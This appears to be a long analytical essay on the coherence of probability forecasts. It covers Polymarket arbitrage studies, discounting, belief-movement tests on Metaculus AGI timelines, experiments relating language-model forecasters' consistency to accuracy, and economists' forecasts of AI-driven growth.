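On a market with real money, a trader could have bought "no" on "before 2030" for 80 cents and "no" on "after 2030 / never" for 16 cents. At least one has to pay $1, so the trader was guaranteed a profit of four cents. Traders who do this raise the prices of the contracts they buy, so the contradiction shrinks until the profit is no longer worth the effort.

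Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, measured how much money traders made this way on Polymarket. They studied 17,218 yes-or-no questions from markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. Some questions stood alone, and others belonged to a market with several outcomes, exactly one of which could come true. Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, so they could see what each account bought and sold. They estimate that traders made about $40 million.

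| Where the prices conflicted | Profit |
|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" on the same question | $10.6 million |
| Several outcomes of one market | $29.0 million |
| Two related markets | $0.1 million |

The ten most successful accounts made about $8.2 million of this, and the top one made $2.0 million with 4,049 transactions. On 7,051 of the questions, the prices of "yes" and "no" added up to noticeably less than $1 at some point.

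These totals probably overstate how often prices contradicted each other. If nobody traded a contract, Saguillo and colleagues carried its last price forward for up to two and a half hours, so they sometimes compared an old price with a new one. When adding up profits, they grouped trades that one account made within about an hour. Suppose a trader buys "yes" for 40 cents, news makes "yes" more likely, and the trader buys "no" for 50 cents. This guarantees a profit of ten cents, even though "yes" and "no" may have added up to $1 the whole time. Traders also ignored unlikely outcomes in markets that had many, so some of the profit wasn't fully guaranteed.

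The small profit from related markets is weak evidence that traders keep those prices consistent, because it covers only the pairs that Saguillo and colleagues identified. For more than 46,000 pairs of markets about the 2024 US elections, they asked a language model whether the outcomes of one market limited those of the other. After a program and then the researchers checked its answers, only 13 pairs remained, and traders had made money on five at most. One pair combined a market on who would win the popular vote with one on whether the popular-vote winner would become president.

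The search also covered only markets with the same end date, which makes sense for elections but excludes the most common link between AI contracts. "AGI before 2027" and "AGI before 2030" end on different dates, so the study would not have compared them. Its $0.1 million figure therefore doesn't measure how well traders enforce the deadline rule.

A follow-up, *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026), examined the orders that traders could have accepted, using 75 million snapshots of Polymarket's order books for 173 basketball games in February and March 2026. Across 3,042 markets, it found only seven exploitable mispricings between "yes" and "no" during play, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. Snapshots were 3.6 to 5.5 seconds apart, so the study missed shorter mispricings and could measure the duration of these seven only roughly.

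Contradictions between related markets were more common. A team that wins by at least two points also wins the game, so a bet on the larger win should never cost more than a bet on the team simply winning. Cheng and colleagues found 290 cases where it did, nearly all during play and mostly in the final minutes. The median case during play lasted 16 seconds, and the median return was about 1%. In 77% of the cases, traders could buy only about 15 contracts on average, which would earn them roughly 15 cents. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of political contracts by Tsang and Yang (2026), which also found too few contracts on offer to make large profits.

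Basketball markets suit arbitrage unusually well because games follow fixed rules, the links between contracts are obvious, and traders get their money back within hours. Contracts on AI in 2030 have none of these advantages.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose that in December 2026, "yes" on "AGI by the end of 2030" costs 33 cents and "yes" on "AGI by the end of 2031" costs 30, which breaks the deadline rule. A trader buys "yes" on the later deadline for 30 cents and "no" on the earlier one for 67, paying 97 cents in total. If AGI arrives by the end of 2030, the "yes" pays $1. If it doesn't, the "no" pays $1 at the end of 2030, and the "yes" pays another $1 if AGI arrives in 2031.

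The trader can't lose, but may have to wait four years for the guaranteed dollar. The annual return is then

(1 / 0.97)^(1/4) − 1 = 0.76%.

If a savings account pays 4% a year, 97 cents would grow to about $1.13 over the same four years, so the trader would earn more by leaving the contradiction alone. At that rate, a pair that pays $1 in four years is worth buying only below about 85 cents, and one that pays in ten years only below about 68 cents. A contradiction of almost 15 points can therefore persist when the payout is four years away, even if every trader sees it. Fees would increase the size of the largest contradiction that can persist, while interest on open bets would make it much smaller. A trader could also sell early if the prices became consistent, but that isn't guaranteed.

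Some contradictions disappear no matter how far off the resolution date is. On Polymarket, anyone can pay $1 to create a "yes" and a "no" contract on the same question. If the two sell for $1.03 together, a trader can create and sell them immediately for a three-cent profit. This doesn't work for contradictions between markets with different deadlines, because the trader has to hold contracts from both.

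The wait for settlement also distorts single prices. Even if nearly everyone is certain AGI won't arrive by the end of 2030, a few enthusiasts could keep the price of "yes" at 14 cents, because buying "no" for 86 cents would earn less than the savings account. The price would then seem to show a 14% chance of AGI, which hardly any trader believes. An event that everyone considers certain could stay at 86 cents for the same reason. An auditor can check for this by looking at contracts on very unlikely events outside AI that settle at the same time. If those also trade at 10 or 14 cents, the price of the AI contract needn't come from excitement about AI.

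The guaranteed dollar also depends on how the platform settles the contracts. The organizers of the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship declared two winners, but Polymarket's rules allowed only one outcome to be true. A dispute over whether some system counts as AGI could easily be worse, and two markets might settle it differently. To prevent this, a Manifold moderator tied one of the platform's yearly AGI markets to a central question in November 2025. If that question resolves "no" for a year and every earlier one, the yearly market must also resolve "no".

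### Forecasts that move too much

Forecasts can also contradict each other over time. The expected-evidence rule implies that a coherent forecaster can't predict the direction of their next revision. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) uses this rule to test how much forecasts move.

They measure the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, and movement as the square of each change in the forecast. For a coherent forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, let q be tomorrow's forecast. Its average must be p, so the average of (q − p)² is the average of q² minus p². The average fall in uncertainty, from p(1 − p) to q(1 − q), is the same amount, because p and the average of q cancel.

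Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance today and is equally likely to give it 45% or 15% tomorrow. Movement, the squared change in the forecast, will be 0.15² = 0.0225 either way. Uncertainty, p(1 − p), is 0.21 today and will be either 0.2475 or 0.1275 tomorrow, for an average of 0.1875. The expected fall in uncertainty is therefore also 0.0225.

Now suppose a forecaster's probabilities for a milestone are 0.20, 0.35, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30.

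| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.0225 | −0.0675 |
| 0.35 to 0.20 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.0900 | −0.0900 |
| 0.50 to 0.30 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| Total | 0.1750 | −0.0500 |

The forecaster moved a lot and ended up less certain than at the start. This is only weak evidence of overreaction to news, because total movement and the total fall in uncertainty have to match only on average. Suppose another forecaster correctly gives 5% to each of many events, then learns what happened. When an event happens, the movement is 0.9025 and uncertainty falls by only 0.0475. When it doesn't, the movement is 0.0025 and uncertainty falls by the same 0.0475. Both average 0.0475 over all the events, but someone who looked only at an event that happened would find far too much movement. People are also more likely to audit a forecast after a large swing,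 which makes a single path even less informative.

A fair test needs many questions, ideally ones that don't depend on the same news. Twenty AI forecasts that all jump after the release of one new model are closer to one observation than to twenty. Because the test squares each change, it ignores the change's direction, so too much movement shows that forecasts are unstable but not whether they are too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI.

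### The moving dates on Metaculus

When the weak AI question opened in January 2020, the forecast was around 2051. The Decoder later reported that it had moved to January 2026, about 25 years earlier. This shift doesn't by itself show that forecasters were biased against AI for years or should have seen the revisions coming.

But the Metaculus date for weak AI then began moving later. It was December 2026 as of December 2024, October 2027 as of October 2025, and June 2028 as of June 2026, which was two years away each time.

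A forecaster can coherently keep putting a milestone two years away, even though this may look like a predictable mistake. Suppose they always give weak AI a 50% chance of arriving within the next two years. If it hasn't arrived after a year, their median date moves a year later. If it had arrived, the question would have closed and we wouldn't see a new date. These probabilities imply a 59% chance that weak AI wouldn't arrive in the 18 months between December 2024 and June 2026, so the delay was not very surprising. The test of movement should therefore use the probability of an event by a fixed deadline instead of the median date.

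The table does this for general AI. The last column is a rough estimate from the published quartiles, assuming that probability grows evenly between them.

| Date of forecast | Median date for general AI | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | 44% |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 52% |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | 37% |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | 36% |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | 51% |

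The first two rows come from Metaculus pages about two months apart, between which the median moved 21 months earlier. Over the whole table, the total movement is about 0.05, while uncertainty barely changed. That is more movement than the test predicts on average, and the five readings must miss some of the swings between them. But it is only a fifth of the movement from one jump between 50% and certainty, and the table covers only one question. The changes also went in both directions, so someone who bet on steadily earlier dates would have lost for most of 2025.

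Wiblin argues in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) that people's AGI timelines have been less stable than the technology. He says timelines grew longer in 2025, then suddenly shorter after new coding agents impressed programmers that December. Yet by the index of AI capabilities he trusts most, progress had sped up in September 2024 and continued at the faster pace throughout. If that's right, forecasters in 2025 had little reason to move their dates later and then back again. Augenblick and Rabin's test should detect this kind of excess movement over many questions.

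Forecasters missed in the same direction almost everywhere, which supports the case for a shared surprise. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with the following 18 months and finds that superforecasters, AI experts and the public all expected slower progress. In 2025, Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He expected 23% on a programming benchmark by the same date, and AI had reached 53% a year early. He also cites an AI Impacts survey from December 2024, newer than the 2023 wave, whose median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude less than two years after the survey.

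Todd says his forecasts missed because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends. Such forecasts can be coherent, but if the fast trend continues, this one uncertainty will make them too low on mathematics, programming and every other benchmark that depends on the trend. Todd also says he gave too little weight to progress speeding up further and misjudged how benchmark scores grow. He could have corrected these errors at the time, so his record seems to combine bad luck with some bias towards slow progress.

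Metaculus is harder to judge. Most individual forecasters who revised their timelines in early 2026 had moved them earlier by April, yet in June the community's date for general AI was only four months earlier than in October. It then moved 27 months earlier within half a year. Forecasters may have reacted slowly to the coding agents, and that delay would be predictable and therefore incoherent. But the timing may also have been reasonable, because the agents were weak evidence about whether a robot could assemble a model car, and striking new results in mathematics arrived during the summer. Telling these explanations apart would require the daily history of many questions. If forecasts usually keep moving in the same direction for months after a surprise, even when nothing new happens, forecasters are updating too slowly.

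## Consistency and accuracy in language-model forecasters

Language models make it easier to test whether consistent forecasters are more accurate, because few people will answer thousands of related questions, while models will answer as many as researchers can pay for. If more consistent models are also more accurate, an auditor could use consistency to choose between forecasts for 2035 before the outcomes are known. Most experiments do find this pattern, but their questions are very different from questions about AI milestones, and the better models may be more accurate for reasons other than consistency.

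### The founding experiment

Paleka and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which newer models have long since replaced. They used two sets of questions with known answers about events after the models' training data ended. The first set contained the 242 questions that passed an automatic check for clarity, out of more than 500 from Metaculus and Manifold that closed between May and mid-August 2024.

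For the second set, a language model wrote 2,621 questions from news articles, and Paleka and colleagues used 1,000 of them. News articles report things that happened, so most of the answers would otherwise have been "yes". To prevent this, a model changed names and other key details in some questions while keeping the theme. A model with internet access then looked up the answers, and fewer than 5% of its answers were wrong.

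GPT-4o combined the questions into groups for ten consistency checks, for example by turning two questions into a third that asked "Will both of the following happen?" Random pairs make strange questions, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. A model therefore scored 2,000 possible pairs for relevance, and each check used only the top 200. Another model rejected groups whose questions didn't have the intended logical relation. Most forecasters then answered 500 groups of questions per check, with each question in a separate query so that they couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

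For each check, Paleka and colleagues calculated the correlation between a forecaster's average violation and its Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The table uses the logarithmic-market measure.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional, with a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
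| "Both" fits the two single forecasts | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And/or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "Either" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| "Either" fits the two single forecasts | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy very well on the platform questions. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation check tended to be less accurate.

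One possible reason is hedging. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, failing only the two conditional checks and the one on "B but not A". These three have the highest correlations on the news questions. On the other seven, forecasters may score well partly by staying close to 50%, which doesn't make their forecasts any better. Paleka and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the pattern is less clear on the platform questions.

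The correlation also depends on the choice of measure. For the expected-evidence check on the platform questions, the same answers give a correlation of 0.20 under the market measure and 0.77 under the frequentist one. For all ten checks combined, the correlation under the frequentist measure is 0.85 on platform questions and 0.66 on news questions.

All these correlations come from only 14 forecasters on the platform questions and 12 on the news questions. With 14 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. The −0.36 correlation for negation could easily be due to chance. The forecasters also weren't independent, because several were the same model with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

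Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. To check this, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined consistency scores correlate more strongly with the Brier scores, but with so few forecasters, the difference between 0.62 and 0.55 means very little, and an auditor could have ranked the models almost as well from their MMLU results alone.

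The correlations exclude forecasters with Brier scores above 0.25, the score for always predicting 50%. Those forecasters were both inaccurate and inconsistent, so including them would have inflated the correlations.

### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship with newer models. They chose two stocks for each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days. The models received a stock's returns over the previous 60 days, but not its name, and forecast whether the next day's return would be a large fall, a small fall, a small rise or a large rise, where "large" meant at least one standard deviation. These four ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as "any rise" or "anything but a large fall", and the models answered a question about each event in a separate session. Including follow-up experiments, the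 study collected 365,100 answers.

| | Best model | Worst model | Pairs of models clearly different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit per dollar staked | 0.002 | 0.199 | 101 of 105 |
| Brier score | 0.197 | 0.216 | 32 of 105 |

The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.91, so the models ranked in nearly the same order on both. Consistency separated the models far more clearly than accuracy did. This helps an auditor with little data, but a hundredfold difference in arbitrage profit corresponded to a difference of only 0.019 in Brier score.

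To see why accuracy varied so little, suppose the right probability of an event is p and the forecast is f. The expected squared error is then

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

No forecaster can avoid the first part. If the scaled returns followed a standard bell curve, a forecaster who knew only the curve would score about 0.205 on the 14 events. That is close to the middle of the models' range, so there was little to gain from understanding companies or the economy. A model did well on these questions mainly by assigning each event a probability close to its usual frequency.

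Usual frequencies are coherent because they all come from the same past days. If a model's answers are incoherent, some of them must therefore differ from the usual frequencies, and the incoherence adds directly to the model's error. For forecasts about AI, the right answer depends on where the trend is going, and a model can be wrong about the trend without contradicting itself. An auditor should therefore probably expect a correlation lower than 0.91 for AI milestones.

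Several of the models also had training data from after the period they were forecasting. That data may have included the outcomes, which could have improved the models' accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a model that had memorized every outcome would also be perfectly consistent. If newer models had memorized more outcomes, this alone could have produced some of the correlation.

### What changes a model's consistency

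Andrews and Sarkar closely studied GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI and the most consistent of the fifteen. It gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so random variation caused little of its incoherence, and averaging the five answers helped only slightly.

Its consistency depended much more on the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Incoherence |
|---|---|
| Add how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
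| Explain how to work out those frequencies and adjust them | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Add an irrelevant or emotional remark | Mostly higher, up to about tenfold |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |

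The remarks included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from a user who felt optimistic about the stock and from one whose gut feeling was "around 70%". The second remark may have pulled the model's answers towards 70%. If it moved every answer a tenth of the way, an event at 30% would rise to 34% while its opposite stayed at 70%, and the two would add up to 104%. Users who state their own forecast before asking a model about AI could distort its answers in the same way.

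The result for headlines is harder to interpret because news can make a forecast more accurate even if the model applies it unevenly across related questions. Andrews and Sarkar don't report whether the headlines improved accuracy, so an auditor shouldn't remove useful information from a prompt just to improve the consistency score.

The model's forecasts were also less coherent when the questions had more logical links. In one experiment, the model forecast the four ranges for stock A and four combinations of A's return with stock B's. In the linked version, the four combinations split one of A's ranges completely, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In the other version, each combination belonged to a different range of A. Both versions had eight questions, but the arbitrage profit was 0.001 higher for the linked one. A similar experiment with two days instead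 of two stocks gave a difference of 0.002, as large as the whole profit in the original test.

A model can look less consistent on linked questions without reasoning any worse about them, because the links give a bettor more ways to exploit the same errors. AI milestones have many links between tasks, occupations and deadlines, so a model will probably look less consistent on them than on a list of separate events, even if its forecasts are equally good.

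Andrews and Sarkar also asked about the return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The arbitrage profit was 0.008, 0.007 and 0.008 respectively, roughly four times the 0.002 for the next day. It didn't grow between two and ten years, so the longer horizon may not have caused the increase. The long-range prompts also included an instruction to assume that the company would still be listed, and this model's consistency often changed when the prompt did.

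### Asking separately or together

A model that contradicts itself across separate chats usually stops doing so when given all the questions at once. Filbry and colleagues tested three models on 30 groups of forecasting questions. In separate chats, the models broke almost every consistency rule more than half the time. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed three of the 30 groups, and Gemma 4, a smaller open model, failed one.

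Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but don't carry the same beliefs from one chat to the next. That seems right, but it makes consistent answers within one chat weak evidence of a consistent view. Suppose a model in separate chats gives 30% to A (remote office work) and 42% to B (every occupation). If asked about both in one chat, it might answer 42% for each, or 30% for A and 20% for B. Both pairs are coherent, and producing either takes only simple arithmetic.

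Giving a model the related questions together doesn't always help either. Kotawala (2026) tried using prompts that took account of the full set of possible outcomes, looking up extra information, and having another model combine the answers. All three methods failed or made the results worse.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether answers are more accurate when they come from a single prompt. It compared separate and joint questions about three options that covered every possibility. Joint answers, rescaled to add up to 100%, had lower error in some cases, but the study did not confirm a gain in accuracy.

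*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that forecasts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. The study used GPT-5.1's forecasts on nearly 1,600 ForecastBench questions and on related questions. When a language model without special training reconciled these forecasts, it removed every violation of the rules tested, but the Brier score got 4% worse. Replacing the same forecasts with the nearest coherent ones also removed every violation, but improved the score by 3%. Both sets of revised forecasts were equally consistent, so consistency alone can't have determined their accuracy. Paleka and colleagues also found no reliable gain in accuracy when they made a forecaster more consistent by correcting its answers against related ones.

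Training a model to forecast more accurately may also make it more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 questions written from news articles. They rewarded correct answers and well-judged confidence, not consistency, yet the model's accuracy improved and its long-term forecasts became more consistent. A model may become more consistent as a side effect of learning more about the world, but it can also learn to be consistent without learning anything about the world.

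### Comparing answers from the same model

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) compares consistency and accuracy within each of seven recent models. This is a useful test because general ability can't explain why some of a model's answers are better than others.

Each problem gives the model some records and asks about something that depends on a hidden fact. For example, a news source reports a claim, and its past reports suggest whether it is careful or careless. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the source is careful. It thinks the claim is 80% likely to be true if the source is careful, and 50% likely if not. By the expected-evidence rule, the chance that the claim is true should then be

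0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%.

If the model answers 75% when asked directly, its direct and indirect answers differ by seven points. Potash asked the model for each number in a separate call. Because he built the problems from known probabilities, he could also calculate the right answer exactly.

The best models were very consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct and indirect answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. These two and DeepSeek V4-Pro were the three most consistent models and the three most accurate.

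For every model, problems with larger conflicts had larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on the least consistent problems as on the most consistent ones. Potash notes that this is partly mechanical, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Harder problems could also make a model both less consistent and less accurate. An auditor can still use a large conflict as a sign that a forecast needs more work.

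A contradiction between a model's direct and indirect answers doesn't show which one to trust. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers conflicted badly, the indirect one was closer to the truth in 64% of cases. For DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5, the direct answers had smaller errors on average. An auditor who always replaced the direct answer with the indirect one would improve Gemini's forecasts but make the other two models' forecasts worse.

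Haiku's direct answers also tended to be higher than its indirect ones, while Gemini's tended to be lower. But most of the incoherence varied from problem to problem, so correcting each model by a fixed amount wouldn't remove much of it.

Potash could identify the better answer only because his problems had exact solutions. His prompts contained all the evidence a model needed, whereas nobody can list all the evidence about when AI will be able to perform every occupation.

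### Calibration without coherence

A model can also look consistent because it is overconfident. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used two-step factual questions, such as "When did the country where Marie Curie was born join the European Union?" The second step alone ("When did Poland join the European Union?") is easier, so a model should be at least as confident about it as about the whole question.

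A Qwen model broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions when asked to state its confidence, but on 31% when its confidence was measured by sampling 16 answers and counting how many agreed. Its stated confidence seemed more consistent because it was almost always close to 100%, which leaves little room for a contradiction. But the calibration error of stated confidence was about three times as large, at 0.78 compared with 0.25 for the sampling measure.

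Some of the 31% may be due to chance, since a share based on 16 answers can easily be off by 10 percentage points. The comparison still supports examining the forecasts themselves before trusting a low incoherence score. A model that assigns 99% or 1% to every AI milestone might pass most checks for the same reason.

Calibration can also improve while coherence gets worse. Matta and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version trained further on human feedback. Calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but violations of the rule for combining the two steps grew by 15%. Telling a smaller Llama model to think step by step reduced its calibration error by 22% and its violations of the same rule by 41%, but hardly changed how much its confidence varied between paraphrases. The paper's abstract therefore goes too far in suggesting that common ways of improving calibration leave violations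 of this rule unchanged.

A coherence check can detect one kind of miscalibration. If exactly one of three outcomes must happen, their frequencies add up to 100%, so a model whose probabilities for them total 114% on average must be overestimating them as a group. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) applies this reasoning to Jev, the commercial model whose probabilities for three labels had this total. The total shows the bias and its direction without any data on outcomes, but it doesn't show which label's probability is too high.

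An auditor could look for the same bias in questions about which company or country will reach various AI milestones first. If the listed candidates cover every possibility and their probabilities add up to 114% on average, the model overestimates candidates' chances when it considers them one at a time. This bias concerns who will be first, so it doesn't show whether the model expects AI to arrive too soon.

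Wording can also produce part of a contradiction. In the tests of Jev, two ways of saying that a label didn't apply gave answers six points apart on average, about as large as the average conflict between "the label applies" and "the label doesn't apply".

### The missing test on AI progress

No published experiment seems to compare consistency with accuracy on questions about AI progress. The closest example in Paleka and colleagues' study is about policy, with questions on whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy by then, and whether both will happen. Andrews and Sarkar warn that their results don't show what would happen outside stock returns.

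Researchers could run such a test now on questions that settle within months, like which benchmark scores AI will reach or how long a software task it can complete. They would ask each model the questions in separate chats and later compare its consistency with its Brier score. They should also check whether consistency predicts accuracy better than general test scores do. Otherwise, the result could again show only that stronger models are better at both.

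Many questions about AI progress depend on the same trend, so testing whether more consistent models are more accurate could mislead if the test covers only one period. In 2025 and 2026, such a test would have favored any model that predicted fast progress, even one whose answers contradicted each other. If progress then slowed, the models' accuracy ranking could reverse without any change in their consistency. A convincing test would need to cover several periods, including at least one in which AI progressed more slowly than forecasters expected.

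## Forecasts that break no rule but fit together badly

Suppose a forecaster gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. Austria is one such country and 7 is less than 8, so the forecasts are coherent. But together they imply that if Russia invades any of these countries, there is a 7 in 8 chance that it invades Austria, which hardly anyone believes. The example comes from *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a study by FutureSearch, which sells AI-generated forecasts.

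Strict consistency checks miss conflicts like this one. To find them, an auditor has to work out a probability the forecaster never stated, usually a conditional one, and judge whether it is believable.

### Working out the unstated probability

A forecaster might give a 30% chance that AI can do all remote office work by the end of 2035 (A) and a 28% chance that it can do the work of every occupation by then (B). B can't happen without A, so P(B given A) is 0.28 divided by 0.30, or about 93%. The forecaster is therefore very confident that if AI can do all remote office work by the end of 2035, it will also be able to do plumbing, surgery and childcare by then.

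The timing makes this harder to believe. Suppose the forecaster also gives A a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2033, which leaves 10% for 2034 and 2035. Even if B always follows when A arrives by 2033, that accounts for only 20 of B's 28 percentage points. The other 8 must come from the 10 points in which A arrives in 2034 or 2035. In at least 80% of those futures, machines go from office work to every other job within two years. I find that very unlikely, but someone who expects AI to design excellent robots within months could defend it.

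Forecasts for different deadlines can also have odd implications. A forecaster who gives A a 30% chance by 2035 and 31% by 2045 obeys the deadline rule. But if A hasn't happened by the end of 2035, these numbers imply only a 1 in 70 chance that it will happen in the next ten years. That makes sense only if the forecaster expects something like a war or a ban to stop AI progress for a long time.

The same calculation works on published forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert's answers gave AGI an unconditional chance of 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. These answers imply that AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has about a 1.6% chance of arriving each year until 2039 and about a 2.6% chance each year from then until 2065. This rise is not suspicious, even though it makes AGI less likely to arrive in any year of the current boom than in 2045, because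 the yearly chance should start low and rise if AGI still needs several advances.

### A model that reviews other models' forecasts

FutureSearch turned this kind of judgment into a score. It tested nine AI agents on 1,430 yes-or-no questions with known answers. The agents searched a frozen copy of the web that showed them nothing from after the forecast date (FutureSearch, *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future*, 2026).

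A language model then went through each agent's forecasts in date order, looking for related forecasts that made little sense together and changing the probabilities until they fit. For Russia and Austria, FutureSearch suggests raising the 8% a little and lowering the 7% a lot. An agent's score is the average number of percentage points by which the model moved that agent's forecasts, so a lower score means a more consistent agent.

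Claude Opus 5 had the lowest score, 0.96 points per question, and was the most accurate, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest, 2.04, and was the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The score, which doesn't use any outcomes, separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents with statistical confidence, compared with 22 for Brier scores.

With nine independent agents, a correlation of 0.85 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.97. But these agents all used Claude or GPT models, and some used the same model with different settings or software. Opus 5's training data also runs up to May 2026, and the questions cover May and June, so it could have already learned some of the answers. FutureSearch looked for signs of this and found none.

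The reviewing model may also have shared the agents' assumptions. FutureSearch doesn't name it, but if it was a Claude model, as the agents were, it could have overlooked mistakes that it would make itself.

A more serious problem is that the score may not measure consistency. Suppose the reviewer forecasts well and just moves every answer towards its own. It would make larger changes to worse forecasts, so the score would track accuracy even if every agent's forecasts were fully consistent.

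The reviewer's changes improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, though only four of the gains were statistically significant. The less consistent agents tended to gain more. FutureSearch thinks this is because they had more inconsistency to repair, but a good forecaster correcting worse ones would produce the same pattern. To test which explanation is right, FutureSearch could have the same model review each forecast without seeing the related ones. If how far the reviewer moved the forecasts still predicted accuracy just as well, consistency would explain little of the pattern.

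FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the result. According to its *World Modeling*, the company reviews its customers' forecasts this way by default. Whenever it updates its own published forecasts about AI labs and the pace of AI progress, it also reconciles them with one another. This may well improve those forecasts, but an outside auditor can no longer treat their consistency as evidence that they are good.

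FutureSearch says frontier agents rarely fail strict logical checks outright. This seems to conflict with tests in which models answering in separate chats broke most rules more than half the time. Those tests counted smaller violations, which probably explains part of the difference. FutureSearch's agents also read dozens of pages before answering, and some of the other tests used older models. In addition, most questions in the benchmark have no related questions, according to FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast*, so the agents had few chances to contradict themselves. FutureSearch doesn't report how many checks the agents failed, and it warns on its product page that an agent answering one question at a time can give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. FutureSearch's claim is most plausible if it means that large violations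 are rare.

FutureSearch also argues that a set of forecasts is seldom both consistent and wrong, because each forecast would have to be defensible on its own while the errors were coordinated across all of them. This argument is reasonable for a mix of questions about elections, share prices and disease, but much weaker for AI progress, where one mistaken belief about the trend can push every forecast in the same direction.

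### Fast AI progress and ordinary growth

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on AI and the economy, economists gave a combination of forecasts that many people in AI find hard to believe. The average economist gave a 61% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, at no greater cost. Yet the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, barely more than the 2.4% of the previous five years.

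We can first check these forecasts for coherence. The overall forecast should equal the weighted average of the forecasts for the three scenarios, as under the expected-evidence rule.

| Economists' forecasts | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (mean) | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | | |
| GDP growth to 2030 (median) | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
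| Labor productivity growth to 2030 (median) | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 2.0% |

The GDP forecasts fit together almost exactly. The productivity forecasts fit less well, because the overall forecast is the same as the one for slow progress, as if the other two scenarios made no difference. This doesn't prove that any economist's forecasts were incoherent, since the median overall forecast needn't equal the weighted average of the medians for each scenario.

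The institute also checked the ranges individual economists gave. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of the economists gave an overall range too narrow to fit with their range for rapid progress and the probability they gave to rapid progress. Some of these mismatches may come from the curves the researchers fitted to the answers.

The tension therefore comes mostly from what economists expect if AI progress is rapid. The 3.3% covers growth from 2025 to 2029, before AI would have had much time to spread. The forecast for 2045 to 2049 is more surprising, because the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% a year even though machines that can do most tasks as cheaply as people would have existed for about 15 years by then. The median AI expert expects 5.3%.

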